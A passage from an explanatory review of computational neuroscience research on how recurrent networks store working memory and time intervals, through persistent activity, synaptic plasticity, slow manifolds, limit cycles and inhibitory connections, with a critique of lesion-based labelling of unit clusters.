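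Pednekar and colleagues picked out the units whose readout weights for "Interval" were more than two standard deviations above the mean. They then used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into regular oscillations, to measure how strongly each unit oscillated at each frequency. Essentially all the units had a rhythm of one cycle every four frames. Those with large readout weights oscillated most strongly, and their activity peaked on the frames where the agent should respond. Pednekar and colleagues conclude that strongly oscillating units have the most influence on the agent's actions.

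They did not lesion or silence any units, so this conclusion comes from the weights alone. The weights are still useful evidence about a unit's direct effect on the output, because a unit's contribution to the readout is its activity times its weight. A unit with a weight of 0.5 whose activity swings between −0.8 and 0.8 moves the score for "Interval" over a range of 0.8. With a weight of 0.05, the same swing moves it over a range of only 0.08. One can therefore calculate, without running the experiment, how hiding a unit from the readout would change the score.

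The readout weights don't show which units keep the rhythm going. A unit with a large readout weight may only receive the rhythm from others and pass it on, like the driven unit y in the earlier two-unit example. The rhythm itself doesn't identify the units that sustain it either. If a network's state repeats every four steps, every unit's activity must too, so "oscillates at the target interval" is another label that nearly every unit will have.

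Two further experiments show that the rhythm reflects the task rather than the video. In one, a red frame signaled when the agent should start marking intervals. The same high-weight units oscillated weakly and at other frequencies before the frame appeared, then strongly at about the target interval. In the other, a trained agent still earned the maximum reward of 5.00 per episode while watching a blank video, so it must have generated the rhythm internally. It earned 4.35 when it watched random frames. Agents that saw only blank, constant or random videos during training never learned the task, so coherent images seem to have been necessary for learning to keep time, but not for keeping time after training.

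The oscillations fit well with Lin and colleagues' findings in their separate policy layer, where the units also oscillated and ramping cells were rare. But in Pednekar and colleagues' task the agent has to act every four frames, so an oscillation could be the clock that times the action or just the command to act. Resetting the high-weight units for a single frame could help distinguish the two. If the later responses all shifted, those units would be part of the clock. If the agent missed one response and then kept to its original timing, the clock would have to be somewhere else.

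## Networks that remember without steadily active units

An RNN can also hold a memory in its connections if their strengths vary with recent activity. Masse, Yang and colleagues trained networks of this kind in *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory* (2019). Many of these networks carried the sample through the delay with almost no trace of it in their units' activity.

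### Synapses that change with use

When a neuron fires, its synapses use up some of their stored neurotransmitter, which weakens them. They also take in calcium, which strengthens them by raising the share of the remaining transmitter that the next spike releases. Masse and colleagues used a model from Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks (2008) that describes a unit's outgoing synapses with two variables. The first, a, is the fraction of transmitter available, and the second, u, is the share of it that a spike releases. Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, give the equations for a closely similar version. If h is the unit's activity, they are

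da/dt = (1 − a)/τ_a − u a h

du/dt = (U − u)/τ_u + U(1 − u) h

The first term in each equation returns the variable to its resting value, 1 for a and U for u. The second term is the effect of activity, which lowers a and raises u. The effective strength of the connection from unit j to unit i is W_ij u_j a_j. W_ij stays fixed after training, but u_j a_j changes during the trial.

Half the units have facilitating synapses, in which the calcium effect outlasts the loss of transmitter. In Kozachkov and colleagues' version, τ_a is 200 milliseconds, τ_u is 1,500 milliseconds and U is 0.15. If a burst of activity raises u from 0.15 to 0.37 and lowers a from 1 to 0.59, and the unit then falls silent, a recovers almost completely within one second. At that point u is still 0.26, so the synapse is 75% stronger than before the burst. After two and a half seconds of silence, it is 28% stronger.

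The other half have depressing synapses, with the two time constants swapped and U set to 0.45. A burst that raises u to 0.78 and lowers a to 0.28 leaves such a synapse 37% weaker a second later. In both cases the change has no effect on the rest of the network until the unit becomes active again. When the test stimulus drives the units, the activity it produces can depend on which sample came before it.

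### Finding out which store the network uses

In the April 2018 preprint of the study, Masse and colleagues trained 20 networks on delayed match-to-sample, each with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory units. The sample was motion in one of eight directions, shown for 500 milliseconds, and the test came after a one-second delay. All of a unit's outgoing synapses shared the same u and a, so each network had 100 activities and 100 synaptic values. At every 10-millisecond step, Masse and colleagues trained one decoder to identify the sample from the activities and another from the synaptic values.

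The synaptic decoder was perfect throughout the delay in all 20 networks. By the end of the delay, the activity decoder was right less than 40% of the time in every network, and in 15 of them it was not significantly better than the 12.5% expected by chance.

Decoding shows where the information is available, but the network might be using only one of its two stores. Masse and colleagues therefore stopped each trial just before the test, shuffled the activities among trials, and let every trial continue with its own synaptic values. Then they shuffled the synaptic values and let every trial keep its own activities. This is the swap test described earlier, applied to many trials at once. They shuffled among trials rather than among units because units differ in their normal level of activity, so mixing units would disturb the network even if its activity carried no memory.

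In 14 of the 15 networks with no detectable sample information in their activity, shuffling the activities had no significant effect on accuracy. Shuffling the synaptic values reduced accuracy to chance. Setting every unit's activity to zero for the last 100 milliseconds of the delay reduced accuracy only slightly. Across all 20 networks, those with more sample information in their activity lost more accuracy when that activity was shuffled (the correlation between decoding accuracy and task accuracy after the shuffle was −0.82), so decoding accuracy was a good guide to how much each network relied on its activity.

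In most of these networks, a search for sample-selective units late in the delay would find almost none, and lesions at that time would suggest that no unit was involved in the memory. The units do matter while the sample is on, because their activity changes the synapses, and again at the test, when the altered synapses affect the response. Khanjanianpak and Valiadeh (2026), in *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory*, still say it is unclear whether a hidden synaptic state contains enough information by itself. In these trained networks the hidden state did contain enough, at least when a test stimulus drove the units.

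Some networks could still hold the memory without informative activity when the delay was 1.5 or 2 seconds, but none could when it was 2.5 seconds, or when Masse and colleagues shortened the two time constants to 100 and 500 milliseconds.

The training also favoured silent storage. Masse and colleagues penalised high activity, on the grounds that firing uses energy in the brain, and they left out connections from a unit to itself, which would have made activity easier to sustain. Wang doubts the energy argument because a population's total spike count does not rise above baseline during the delay. If Wang is right, the penalty may make silent storage more common in the models than in the brain.

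### When the network has to transform the item

Masse and colleagues then trained 20 networks on a version in which the correct test was rotated 90 degrees clockwise from the sample. These networks had more sample information in their activity at the end of the delay, and shuffling either store harmed all of them. However, the input weights, rather than the delay activity, performed most of the rotation.

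The key units were inhibitory and had depressing synapses. Such a unit responded least to a sample 90 degrees counterclockwise from its preferred direction, so its synapses were still at full strength after that sample. The matching test for that sample was the unit's preferred direction. The unit therefore responded strongly to the test while its synapses were at full strength, and it affected the rest of the network most when the answer was "match".

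To rule out this shortcut, Masse and colleagues gave the rule only after the sample had disappeared. A cue halfway through the delay indicated whether the test should be the same as the sample or rotated, so the input weights couldn't encode the sample to suit the rule. None of the 20 networks held the sample without sustained activity on either kind of trial. Shuffling the synaptic values still harmed every network's performance, so the networks were using both activity and synaptic values to store the sample.

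In a third task, three tests followed the sample, and the network had to indicate whether each one matched it. In one version, a non-matching test was often repeated, so the network had to distinguish a test that matched the sample from one that merely matched the previous test. With these repeats, the sample remained decodable from activity through all three delays in 19 of 20 networks. Without them, it was no longer decodable from activity by the third delay in 18 of 20 networks.

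Masse and colleagues measured how similarly the synapses were tuned to the sample and the first test, using an index that is 1 when the tunings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The index was 0.92 without repeats and 0.23 with them. When they silenced the inhibitory units with facilitating synapses for 200 milliseconds before the first test, the index rose from 0.23 to 0.52, and accuracy fell more than when they silenced any of the other three types of unit. The activity of these units during the delay therefore mattered mainly for keeping the sample and the test in different forms, while the sample itself was stored mostly in the synapses.

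Across the tasks, sample information in late-delay activity correlated at 0.79 with a measure of manipulation, defined as one minus the similarity between the units' tuning early in the sample and the synapses' tuning at the end of the delay. This measure describes how much a network changed the item, which may be more than the task required, so the interventions are better evidence than the correlation. *Reevaluating the Role of Persistent Neural Activity in Short-Term Memory* (Masse, Rosen and Freedman, 2020) also links the mechanism of short-term memory to the demands of the task. Wang goes further, arguing that silent mechanisms suit passive traces but not working memory, which involves manipulating information. The results support this only in part, because the networks needed both their synapses and their activity when the task required manipulation.

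Kozachkov and colleagues looked for silent storage in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of one monkey, which matched objects after delays of one to four seconds. A decoder's ability to identify the object fell steadily from the start of the delay, and most of the information was gone after about a second. Another decoder could still distinguish delay activity from activity before the sample, so the population had not returned to baseline, even though its activity carried little information about which object to remember.

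Kozachkov and colleagues trained roughly 2,000 networks. Those with changing synapses reproduced the fall in decoding seen in the recordings and stored the sample in their synapses, while simple RNNs with fixed synapses stored it in their activity. Synaptic storage is therefore a plausible explanation for the recordings, but the comparison relied on how one decoding curve rose and fell over time. The same curve could appear if another brain region held the memory.

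*Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations* (2023) also shows this contrast, between an RNN and a network that remembers only through synaptic changes. The second network's average activity dropped when the delay began and returned at the signal to respond, whereas the RNN's units soon settled at fairly steady values.

### Fixed and variable delays

A network with fixed synapses must keep the memory in its activity, but the activity need not be steady. Orhan and Ma (2019), in *A diverse range of factors affect the nature of neural representations underlying short-term memory*, trained RNNs on several memory tasks and found a spectrum, from the same units staying active through the delay to units peaking one after another. Fixed delays, tasks with a complex time course and strong coupling between units made the activity more sequential. Variable delays, simpler tasks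 and brief strengthening of connections between units that were active together made it more persistent.

The delay probably has this effect because it determines when the network must be able to read out the sample. If the delay is always the same, this happens at one known moment, and the activity can take any path that arrives in the right state at that moment. If the delay varies, the same readout has to work whenever the test comes, and the simplest way to achieve this is to keep the relevant activity constant.

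Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplexing working memory and time in the trajectories of neural networks*, found RNNs in which each cue started a different sequence. The sequence indicated the cue, and the position within it indicated the elapsed time. A unit in such a sequence can be both a time cell and sample-selective. A network may develop these sequences because it helps to know when the memory will be needed.

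Xie, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe the same effect of the delay in networks trained on eye-movement tasks (*Neural Mechanisms of Working Memory Accuracy Revealed by Recurrent Neural Networks*). With fixed delays, activity tended to rise and peak at a particular point in the trial, a result they credit to earlier work. Activity was more stable when delays varied between 0 and 3 seconds. They labelled a unit as persistently active if its activity was significantly higher during the delay than before the cue. Typically, 150 to 200 of a network's 256 units qualified. A unit that peaks briefly could pass this test as easily as one that stays active, so the label can't be used to infer how the delays varied in training.

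The labelled activity predicted the networks' errors. A cue appeared at one of eight places on a ring, and after the delay the network had to indicate a direction within 36 degrees of it. For each unit, Xie and colleagues took the activity in the last second of the delay and subtracted the median for the same cue. They compared the result with how far the response had deviated toward the unit's preferred location. If the cue was at 90 degrees and a unit that preferred 135 degrees was more active than usual, the response tended to land a little above 90. They subtracted the median because different cues produce both different activity and different responses, which would have created a correlation by itself.

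The errors suggest drift. In fully trained networks, most wrong responses fell only slightly outside the 36-degree limit, whereas a network that had lost the memory would have responded all round the ring, as the networks did early in training. Xie and colleagues say the drift caused the errors. This must be true of the network as a whole, because the response is calculated from its state. But a correlation between one unit's drift and the errors doesn't show whether that unit helped cause them, since a unit driven by others would drift along with them.

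### Four mechanisms for one task

Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained networks with different starting connections on the same task. Each network received two noisy stimuli separated by a delay and had to respond according to their combination. After training, the researchers ran each trial to the end of the delay, then kept the network running without input to see where its state would go. The 1,524 trained networks fell into four groups.

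| Mechanism | Networks | Share | State when run on from the end of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 | 46% | Stays where it is |
| Indirect fixed point | 534 | 35% | Moves to a different fixed point, the same one after every stimulus |
| Limit cycle | 182 | 12% | Settles into a repeating loop |
| Mixed | 105 | 7% | Moves to a fixed point or a loop, depending on the stimulus |

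Direct networks had steady activity during the delay and worked like the attractor models in the first section, with a separate resting state for each memory. Indirect networks had only one fixed point, and the memory was in the path toward it, not in the point itself. Along this path, the state crossed a slow manifold, a region in which it moves very slowly in some directions, so states that began apart stayed apart for a while. Zipser's network held its graded quantity in much the same way.

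A network can preserve a memory while the activity of each unit slowly changes. Suppose that after sample A, one unit's activity falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the delay while another's rises from 0.2 to 0.8. After sample B, the first falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while the second rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The two activities always sum to 1.0 after A and 0.5 after B, so a readout that adds them can recover the sample at any time. Both units would be classified as ramping cells, and neither would appear to store the memory.

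Ghazizadeh and Ching's training rewarded networks for keeping a weighted sum of the activities constant during the delay, so it partly built in this arrangement. Their survey is therefore evidence that several mechanisms can meet the same requirement, but weaker evidence of how common each would be under other training methods.

When Ghazizadeh and Ching made the delay five times as long as in training, the direct networks were unaffected. The indirect networks performed well up to twice the original delay, then got gradually worse. Slow decay would produce this pattern. If differences between states shrink with a time constant of five delays, 82% of a difference remains after one delay, 67% after two and 37% after five.

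Noise in the first stimulus had the opposite effect. Modest noise ruined the direct networks' performance, while the indirect networks tolerated much more. In a direct network, noise that builds up during the stimulus can push the state into the region around the wrong fixed point, and the network then holds the wrong memory without further error. This is consistent with the usual claim that attractors correct small disturbances, which applies to memories already in place.

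The initial connections influenced which mechanism appeared. Strong, varied connections from the output back to the network favoured direct fixed points, while weak ones led to indirect fixed points and limit cycles. The sparsity of the initial connections made no significant difference. A researcher who trained only one network could therefore have found either steadily active units or a passing sequence of activity, depending on an initial setting unrelated to the task.

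### Slow points and limit cycles

*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (Kurtkaya, Dinc et al., 2025) reports a similar choice of mechanism in an even simpler task. The network starts in a given state and has to keep its output at 0 for a set delay, then switch it to 1. Steady activity in one group of units cannot solve this task, because the output has to change without any new input. Kurtkaya and colleagues restricted the connections among 100 units so that two variables described the recurrent dynamics, which let them plot the state's movement in two dimensions.

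One solution used slow points, where the state almost stops moving. The state moved slowly past them during the delay, then quickly to the region where the output was 1. The other solution used a limit cycle, a loop that the state follows indefinitely, reaching the response region at the right time. In both solutions the units peaked in sequence, and the two looked alike during the trial. Afterward, the slow-point network settled into steady activity, while the limit-cycle network repeated the sequence and responded again.

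Whether the networks formed slow points or limit cycles depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. With a 75-millisecond delay, low learning rates produced slow points and higher ones produced limit cycles. One network with a longer delay first formed a line of slow points, which gradually curved into a limit cycle as training continued.

A small change in the task had a similar effect. Kurtkaya and colleagues required the network to stop responding and keep its output at 0 for another 30 milliseconds. Networks trained this way mostly learned limit cycles, while those trained without the extra period tended to settle at a fixed point. A network can perform the original task by staying in the response state forever, but this fails if the response has to end. An experimenter might add a short pause after an animal's response for practical reasons,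 which could change the mechanism that a model of the experiment learns.

Longer delays also made limit cycles more common. The standard model of a slow point explains why:

dx/dt = x² + r

If r is negative, there are two fixed points and the state can get stuck at one of them. If r is slightly above zero, the fixed points disappear, but the state still slows down near x = 0 and takes a time T = π/√r to pass. With r = 0.01 this is 31.4 time units. Doubling the delay to 62.8 requires r = 0.0025. Raising r by 0.0001 shortens the first delay by 0.16 units but the second by 1.2, because the effect of an error in r grows with T³.

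Long delays therefore require small, precise steps in training. Kurtkaya and colleagues derived a maximum learning rate for slow points, above which the network cannot learn the task:

α_max ∝ T^(−β), with β between 4 and 5

Doubling the delay lowers the maximum learning rate α by a factor of 16 to 32. A rough argument gives the same range. If the response is wrong by a time δT in a trial of length about T, the average error is about δT/T. Because r shrinks as 1/T², the slope of the response time with respect to r grows as T³, and the slope of the error grows as T³/T = T². A training step therefore changes r by about αT². This change must be smaller than r, or the step may make r negative and trap the state, so α must fall as T⁻⁴. Responding within a fixed margin of the right time requires steps in r smaller than about 1/T³, so α must fall as T⁻⁵.

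By the same reasoning, a longer delay restricts the learning rate less for limit cycles than for slow-point solutions. If the state moves round a loop at speed ω, the delay T is proportional to 1/ω, so the effect of an error in ω grows only as T². The maximum learning rate then falls as T⁻² to T⁻³, so doubling the delay lowers it by a factor of 4 to 8. When the delay is long or the learning rate is high, training can reach a limit cycle even where it can no longer reach a slow-point solution.

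Kurtkaya and colleagues checked their predictions by training more than 35,000 RNNs, without the restriction on connections, to distinguish two cues and respond after a delay. The networks had little trouble when they didn't have to withhold their output, which suggests that waiting was the hard part. The simpler task has only one item to remember, so its mechanisms are ways to measure a delay. They apply to memory for a sample only when a network has to both remember the sample and time the delay, as in the cue task.

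### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Varying the training settings doesn't always lead to different solutions. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained RNNs to add up one of two noisy inputs, using ten random starts at each of four strengths of starting weights. All the networks learned the same solution, storing the running total along a line of fixed points. This task requires the output to be right at every moment, which leaves much less freedom than a task with a delay during which the network can do anything.

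Qian and Pehlevan therefore trained a second network with a penalty for resembling the first. Let X be the second network's activity over many trials and time steps, and Y the first's. The resemblance is the share of Y that a linear combination of the units in X can predict:

r²(X, Y) = 1 − min_M ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

Training then minimises the task error plus λ times a slightly smoothed version of this score, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A third network can have a penalty for resembling each of the first two, and so on. Qian and Pehlevan first remove the part of the activity that drives the output, because any two networks that give the right answers have to share it.

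It matters which network's activity is used to predict the other's. Suppose the second network copies the first one's solution and adds unrelated activity with 99 times the variance. The first network's activity would then predict only 1% of the variance in the second's, so a penalty on that prediction would have almost no effect. Qian and Pehlevan's penalty would detect the copy because it uses the opposite direction, and the second network's activity still predicts all of the first's.

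The penalised networks solved the tasks without storing information in fixed points or slow manifolds. In the addition task, their activity oscillated. In the three-bit flip-flop task, a network has to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three input channels. Trained RNNs usually hold each of the eight combinations at its own fixed point, but the penalised networks held them in activity that kept changing. Their representations were also less linear, so a linear decoder or a score for single units could miss more of the stored information. They outperformed the standard networks on some tests outside the range of the training conditions.

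The method shows that a network can learn such solutions. It doesn't show that brains use them, because the penalty favors any difference, whether or not it is biologically plausible. But the result weakens a common argument for attractors, that every trained network develops them. The agreement among standard RNNs may reflect how researchers train them more than what the task requires.

### What a delay-active label can establish

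Steady activity in a unit during the delay is more informative about the memory mechanism than changing activity. In Ghazizadeh and Ching's survey, activity that stayed constant when the network kept running meant a direct fixed point, while changing activity was compatible with all the other mechanisms. Over a single delay, however, steady activity looks the same as a slow enough drift. Labels based on average activity don't separate steady from changing activity, so a brief peak and a constant level can get the same label.

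A missing label is even weaker evidence if the synapses can change. An ordinary RNN with no sample-dependent activity during the delay must have forgotten the sample, but Masse and colleagues' networks could still hold it in their synapses. An experimenter who records only spikes from an animal cannot rule out this possibility.

Testing the network with a delay much longer than the trained one can distinguish mechanisms that look alike at the trained length, especially if the researcher also records what the network does without a test stimulus. Memories at fixed points should last, those on a slow manifold should fade, and a limit cycle should repeat its sequence. A synaptic memory should fade as its two variables, u and a, return to rest, and resetting them should erase it immediately. These experiments identify a mechanism for the network as a whole, but testing whether one labelled group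 of units carries the memory still requires a timed lesion of that group.

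## A memory cluster whose removal disrupts only the delay

The best evidence that labelling units by their activity can identify a group with a distinct function comes from Osako and colleagues. They recorded from mice, labelled one cluster of neurons "memory maintenance", and silenced its counterpart in trained RNNs for part of the trial. The networks failed only when the silencing came late in a delay.

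### A task with two things to remember

The mice heard two tones with one second between them. Each tone lasted 0.3 seconds and was either low (3 kHz) or high (14 kHz). One second after the second tone, a spout moved within reach. Licking it brought water if the tones matched and a puff of air if they differed. The mice were right on 76% of trials.

The second delay makes this task useful. In the first delay, the mouse has to remember a tone, but by the second it has heard both tones and only needs to remember whether to lick. Osako and colleagues balanced the tone pairs in their analysis, so the first tone did not predict the lick.

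A decoder trained to distinguish low from high first tones using prefrontal activity late in the first delay could also distinguish "lick" from "don't lick" trials late in the second delay, with the low tone corresponding to licking. A decoder trained on the second delay also worked on the first. This overlap was weaker in the parietal cortex. In the prefrontal cortex, it was greater in sessions where the mice performed better and absent when the same mice heard the tones with the spout out of reach.

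Osako and colleagues conclude that the prefrontal cortex has a general-purpose store, which holds a tone in one delay and a plan in the next. The mice began training with only low–low and low–high pairs, so at first a low second tone always meant water. The researchers think this is why low tones and licking ended up on the same side of the decoder. If so, the shared signal might partly reflect an expected reward. They found that neither a bias toward one tone nor the act of licking explained the overlap, but a better test would be to start some mice on high tones. In those mice, high tones should fall on the same side as licking.

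### What the clusters did

The 515 prefrontal neurons fell into four clusters. The stimulus cluster, as Osako and colleagues called it, distinguished the tones while they played. A second cluster did too, and also distinguished licking from not licking in the second delay. The memory cluster distinguished the tones in the first delay and the planned responses in the second. The fourth cluster may have reflected a bias in the animals' behaviour. The 241 parietal neurons divided less neatly into three clusters, two of which distinguished the tones while they played and the planned responses later.

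Osako and colleagues checked the labels against their decoders. The stimulus cluster had the largest weights when a decoder read the first tone as it played, and the memory cluster contributed strongly in both delays. This agreement is reassuring, but some of it was likely because the weights and the clusters come from the same recordings.

Neurons in the memory cluster also fluctuated more with each other than with neurons in other clusters. We would expect this of a real group, but Sederberg and Nemenman (2020) also found stronger correlations between units with the same preference in a random network built without groups. The clusters did not differ in the location of their neurons or in spike shape, which often indicates whether a neuron is excitatory or inhibitory.

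In separate mice, Osako and colleagues used light to silence the excitatory neurons of the whole prefrontal or parietal region for 0.3 seconds at one of six points in the trial. Accuracy fell in every case except when they silenced the parietal cortex early in the first delay. Both regions therefore matter for the task, but silencing a whole region can't show what one cluster within it does. The evidence about what each cluster contributes so far comes from networks, but the researchers now plan to inhibit the clusters themselves in mice, according to MIT's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* (2026), which accompanied the study's publication in *Nature Neuroscience*.

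### Networks fitted to the recordings

A data-fitted network is an RNN trained to reproduce recorded neural activity as well as, or instead of, solving a task. Osako and colleagues' networks did both. Each had 450 units, which followed the rule

h(t) = (1 − α) h(t−1) + α φ(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + noise)

The factor α sets how quickly a unit responds, and φ(z) = ln(1 + e^z) keeps activities positive, like firing rates. The input x(t) signalled the high tone, the low tone and the instruction to wait. Training minimised the sum of two errors:

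L = Σ M (z − ẑ)² + Σ (r − r̂)²

The first sum compares the network's outputs z with the correct outputs ẑ. M gives errors more weight at important moments such as the response. The second sum compares each fitted unit's activity r with r̂, the average activity of one recorded neuron at the same point in the same kind of trial.

Of the 450 units, 389 were each trained to match the activity of a neuron, and the other 61 had no such constraint. Osako and colleagues report 77 units in the stimulus cluster and 312 in the memory cluster in a figure legend, but their methods section reverses these numbers. The networks left out the other two prefrontal clusters, including a group of neurons that carried information about the tones and, later, the planned response.

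Training continued until the networks were right on more than 99% of trials. They matched the mice's average neural activity well, but they were much better than the mice at the task.

A fitted network has some advantages over one trained only on the task, because its units have the response profiles of real neurons and a lesion can therefore test labels that came from an animal. But its connections may not match those in a real brain. Osako and colleagues pooled neurons from different sessions, so many of the units imitate neurons from different brains, which could not have been connected. The recurrent matrix also has 202,500 weights, and many different settings of them could produce the same averages. Fitting a network to only part of a circuit can also mislead, as later experiments on mice show.

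### Silencing one cluster at a time

Osako and colleagues trained 20 networks and set every unit in one cluster to zero during one of five periods. The table gives times in milliseconds from the start of the first tone and the periods whose activity they had used to define the clusters.

| Period | Used to define clusters | Lesion | Stimulus cluster silenced | Memory cluster silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
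| Before the first tone | no | −100 to 0 | no impairment | no impairment |
| First tone | 0 to 500 | 0 to 400 | impaired | no impairment |
| Late first delay | 800 to 1,300 | 800 to 1,300 | no impairment | impaired |
| Second tone | 1,300 to 1,800 | 1,300 to 1,700 | impaired | no impairment |
| Late second delay | 2,100 to 2,600 | 2,100 to 2,600 | no impairment | impaired |

The results were consistent across the 20 networks. Silencing a cluster also moved the population's activity much further off its normal path during the cluster's own periods than at other times.

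The size of the memory cluster can't by itself explain this pattern. If the cluster has 312 units, silencing it removes 69% of the network, which would impair almost any network. But silencing the same 312 units during a tone did no damage, while silencing the 77 units of the stimulus cluster did. If the methods section has the right numbers, the stimulus cluster is the larger one, and the network could do without it during the delays.

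Differences in activity might explain this result, though. A lesion sets a unit's activity to zero, so it does little to a unit whose activity is already close to zero. Osako and colleagues defined the clusters by when neurons responded, trained the networks to reproduce those responses, and then silenced the clusters in nearly the same periods, which were identical for the late delays. Units chosen because they are active late in the delay will probably be less active during the tones, and removing units with little activity should have little effect in any network.

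In a network that passes a memory along a chain, each unit is active briefly before it activates the next. If these units are sorted by their activity into "early" and "late" groups, silencing either group will do harm only during that group's part of the delay, even though every unit does the same job. Such a timed lesion confirms when a group is needed, but it doesn't show that the group performs a different computation from the others.

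Osako and colleagues' case is better than the chain in one respect. Their networks needed the same memory cluster in both delays, which were separated by tones, and the same stimulus cluster for both tones. A simple chain would not by itself produce this reuse. Many of the recorded neurons respond in both delays, and the lesions show that a network with such neurons can come to depend on them in both. But the networks were likely to reuse the clusters because they were fitted to activity that already showed this pattern.

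The result is a little more informative because nothing in the training stopped the 61 free units from storing the first tone. The tone is a single bit, which one unit with strong feedback could store, yet the networks still failed without the memory cluster. Perhaps the free units never learned to store the tone. They may also have stored it but lost it when most of their input suddenly disappeared, in which case the memory cluster would support the memory without being the only place that holds it.

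Osako and colleagues' main results do not include lesions of random units, which would help separate these explanations. But as with Lin and colleagues' time cells, a random set as large as the memory cluster would consist mostly of units from the cluster. A better test would compare silencing 77 memory units with silencing 77 units from outside the cluster that had about the same total activity at that moment. If silencing the memory units still had a larger effect, their activity level could not be the reason. Swapping the cluster's activity between a low-tone trial and a high-tone trial would show whether the cluster carried the tone or only kept the rest of the network running.

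### Where the first tone is during the second

Osako and colleagues report that silencing the memory cluster during the second tone, and until 100 milliseconds after it ended, did not impair the network's comparison of the two tones. The comparison requires a memory of the first tone while the second is playing, so the other units must already have held that information when the second tone began.

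The effect of the lesion late in the first delay is consistent with this if the memory cluster drives the other units throughout the delay. Silencing the cluster for the 500 milliseconds before the second tone would then erase the memory everywhere, whereas silencing it from the start of the second tone would leave a trace in the other units that lasted long enough for the comparison. On this account, the memory cluster stores the first tone and other units use that memory, a division similar to the one between storage and comparator units in the 1998 model of Moody and colleagues.

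Osako and colleagues also cut the connections from the stimulus cluster to the memory cluster while the tones were on, leaving both clusters active, and accuracy fell. They infer that the stimulus cluster passes information about the tone to the memory cluster during this time, which is the natural reading of the result.

However, silencing the memory cluster during the tones did no harm, even though it should erase everything the cluster has received from the stimulus cluster. The networks must have been able to load the memory afterward. Maybe a silenced cluster restarts from a neutral state that later input can still set correctly, while a cluster that stays active without its usual input gets stuck in a wrong state. If so, cutting the connections does harm by causing this wrong state, and not only by withholding the tone from the memory cluster.

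Silencing each cluster early in the delay, between 400 and 800 milliseconds after the first tone begins, would settle this, but Osako and colleagues did not do so. Silencing the mouse prefrontal cortex in that period reduced accuracy, so something important probably happens then. If the stimulus cluster is still passing on information about the tone early in the delay, silencing it then should also reduce accuracy, and "stimulus" would be too narrow a name for it.

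### Do neurons come in functional clusters?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether clusters like these are common. The alternative is random mixed selectivity, in which each neuron responds to its own arbitrary combination of task variables and the population forms a continuum. A decoder can still read out any variable by weighting the neurons, so successful decoding isn't evidence for either view.

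Osako and colleagues cite two studies of the frontal cortex as evidence for clusters: *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, by Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), and *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (2022). Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) argued instead for mixed selectivity in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*. Osako and colleagues also acknowledge that Posani and colleagues more recently found no modular organisation in most brain areas.

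They suggest that whether clusters appear depends on the task. Studies that find no clusters often use tasks in which a stimulus leads directly to a response, such as indicating where something appeared. In their own task, the same first tone can lead to licking or to holding still, depending on what follows. They cite Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2022), who reported in *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics* that networks developed subgroups when their tasks required a flexible mapping from input to output.

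This reasonable hypothesis predicts that the same neurons should look more clustered when the animal switches from a simple task to a flexible one. But a flexible task evidently doesn't guarantee clusters. Match-to-sample is flexible, and the larger networks of Moody and colleagues solved a version of it with individual units that both stored and compared stimuli. The parietal neurons in Osako and colleagues' recordings passed the ePAIRS test for clustering, but their clusters did not separate stimulus processing from memory.

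Osako and colleagues also leave open whether learning creates a memory cluster or recruits an existing one. Recordings from mice before and after training could help answer this.

### Memory in the connections between inhibitory units

A researcher can also divide a circuit by connection type, without first deciding which units are "memory" units. This requires each unit to be either excitatory or inhibitory, as most neurons are. Osako and colleagues did not constrain their networks this way.

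In 2021, two computational neuroscientists trained 40 networks of spiking units on a match-to-sample task with a delay of 0.75 seconds. Each network had 160 excitatory and 40 inhibitory units. They labelled each unit by its timescale, which is how long its random fluctuations last at rest. They measured this before the sample appeared, so the label did not depend on the sample or the delay. The median timescale was 122 milliseconds in the trained networks, 109 in neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, and 7 in untrained networks. In the trained networks, units with long timescales carried more information about the sample through the delay than units with short ones.

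To find the connections responsible, they randomly rewired one type at a time: excitatory to excitatory, excitatory to inhibitory, inhibitory to excitatory, or inhibitory to inhibitory. Only rewiring the connections between inhibitory units shortened the timescales significantly, and it also damaged the sample information most. In another 26 networks that had learned the task poorly, with about 72% accuracy, weakening the connections between inhibitory units by 30% made the memory worse and strengthening them by 30% improved it. Changing the connections between excitatory units had no significant effect.

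This may seem odd, since the usual explanation for lasting activity is that excitatory cells keep one another going. But two units that inhibit each other can also store a bit, as long as each receives a steady input. With σ as before, let

x(t+1) = σ(4 − 8y(t)) and y(t+1) = σ(4 − 8x(t))

If x starts high and y starts low, they stay near 0.98 and 0.02, because the active unit suppresses the other, which is then too weak to suppress it in return. If y starts high and x starts low, that pattern lasts too. If the inhibition is halved from 8 to 4, both units end up at 0.74 whichever one starts high, so the memory is lost. The units and their steady input are the same as before, and only the connections between the units are weaker.

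The 2021 networks worked roughly this way. Their inhibitory units formed two groups, each responding more strongly to a different sample, and inhibition was stronger between the groups than within them. Strengthening inhibition between the groups improved the memory, while strengthening it within them impaired it. These opposite effects are good evidence that the pattern of inhibition mattered, not just the total amount.

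Aquino and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in networks that had to remember which of two rules applied. As described earlier, halving the connections between inhibitory units severely impaired these networks, while halving those between excitatory units had very little effect. Weakening the connections from inhibitory to excitatory units reduced accuracy significantly, and weakening those in the reverse direction reduced it modestly.

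The number of connections can't explain this ranking. A network with 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory units has 640,000 possible connections between excitatory units and only 40,000 between inhibitory ones. Aquino and colleagues confirmed that the class of connections with the largest effect was also the smallest.

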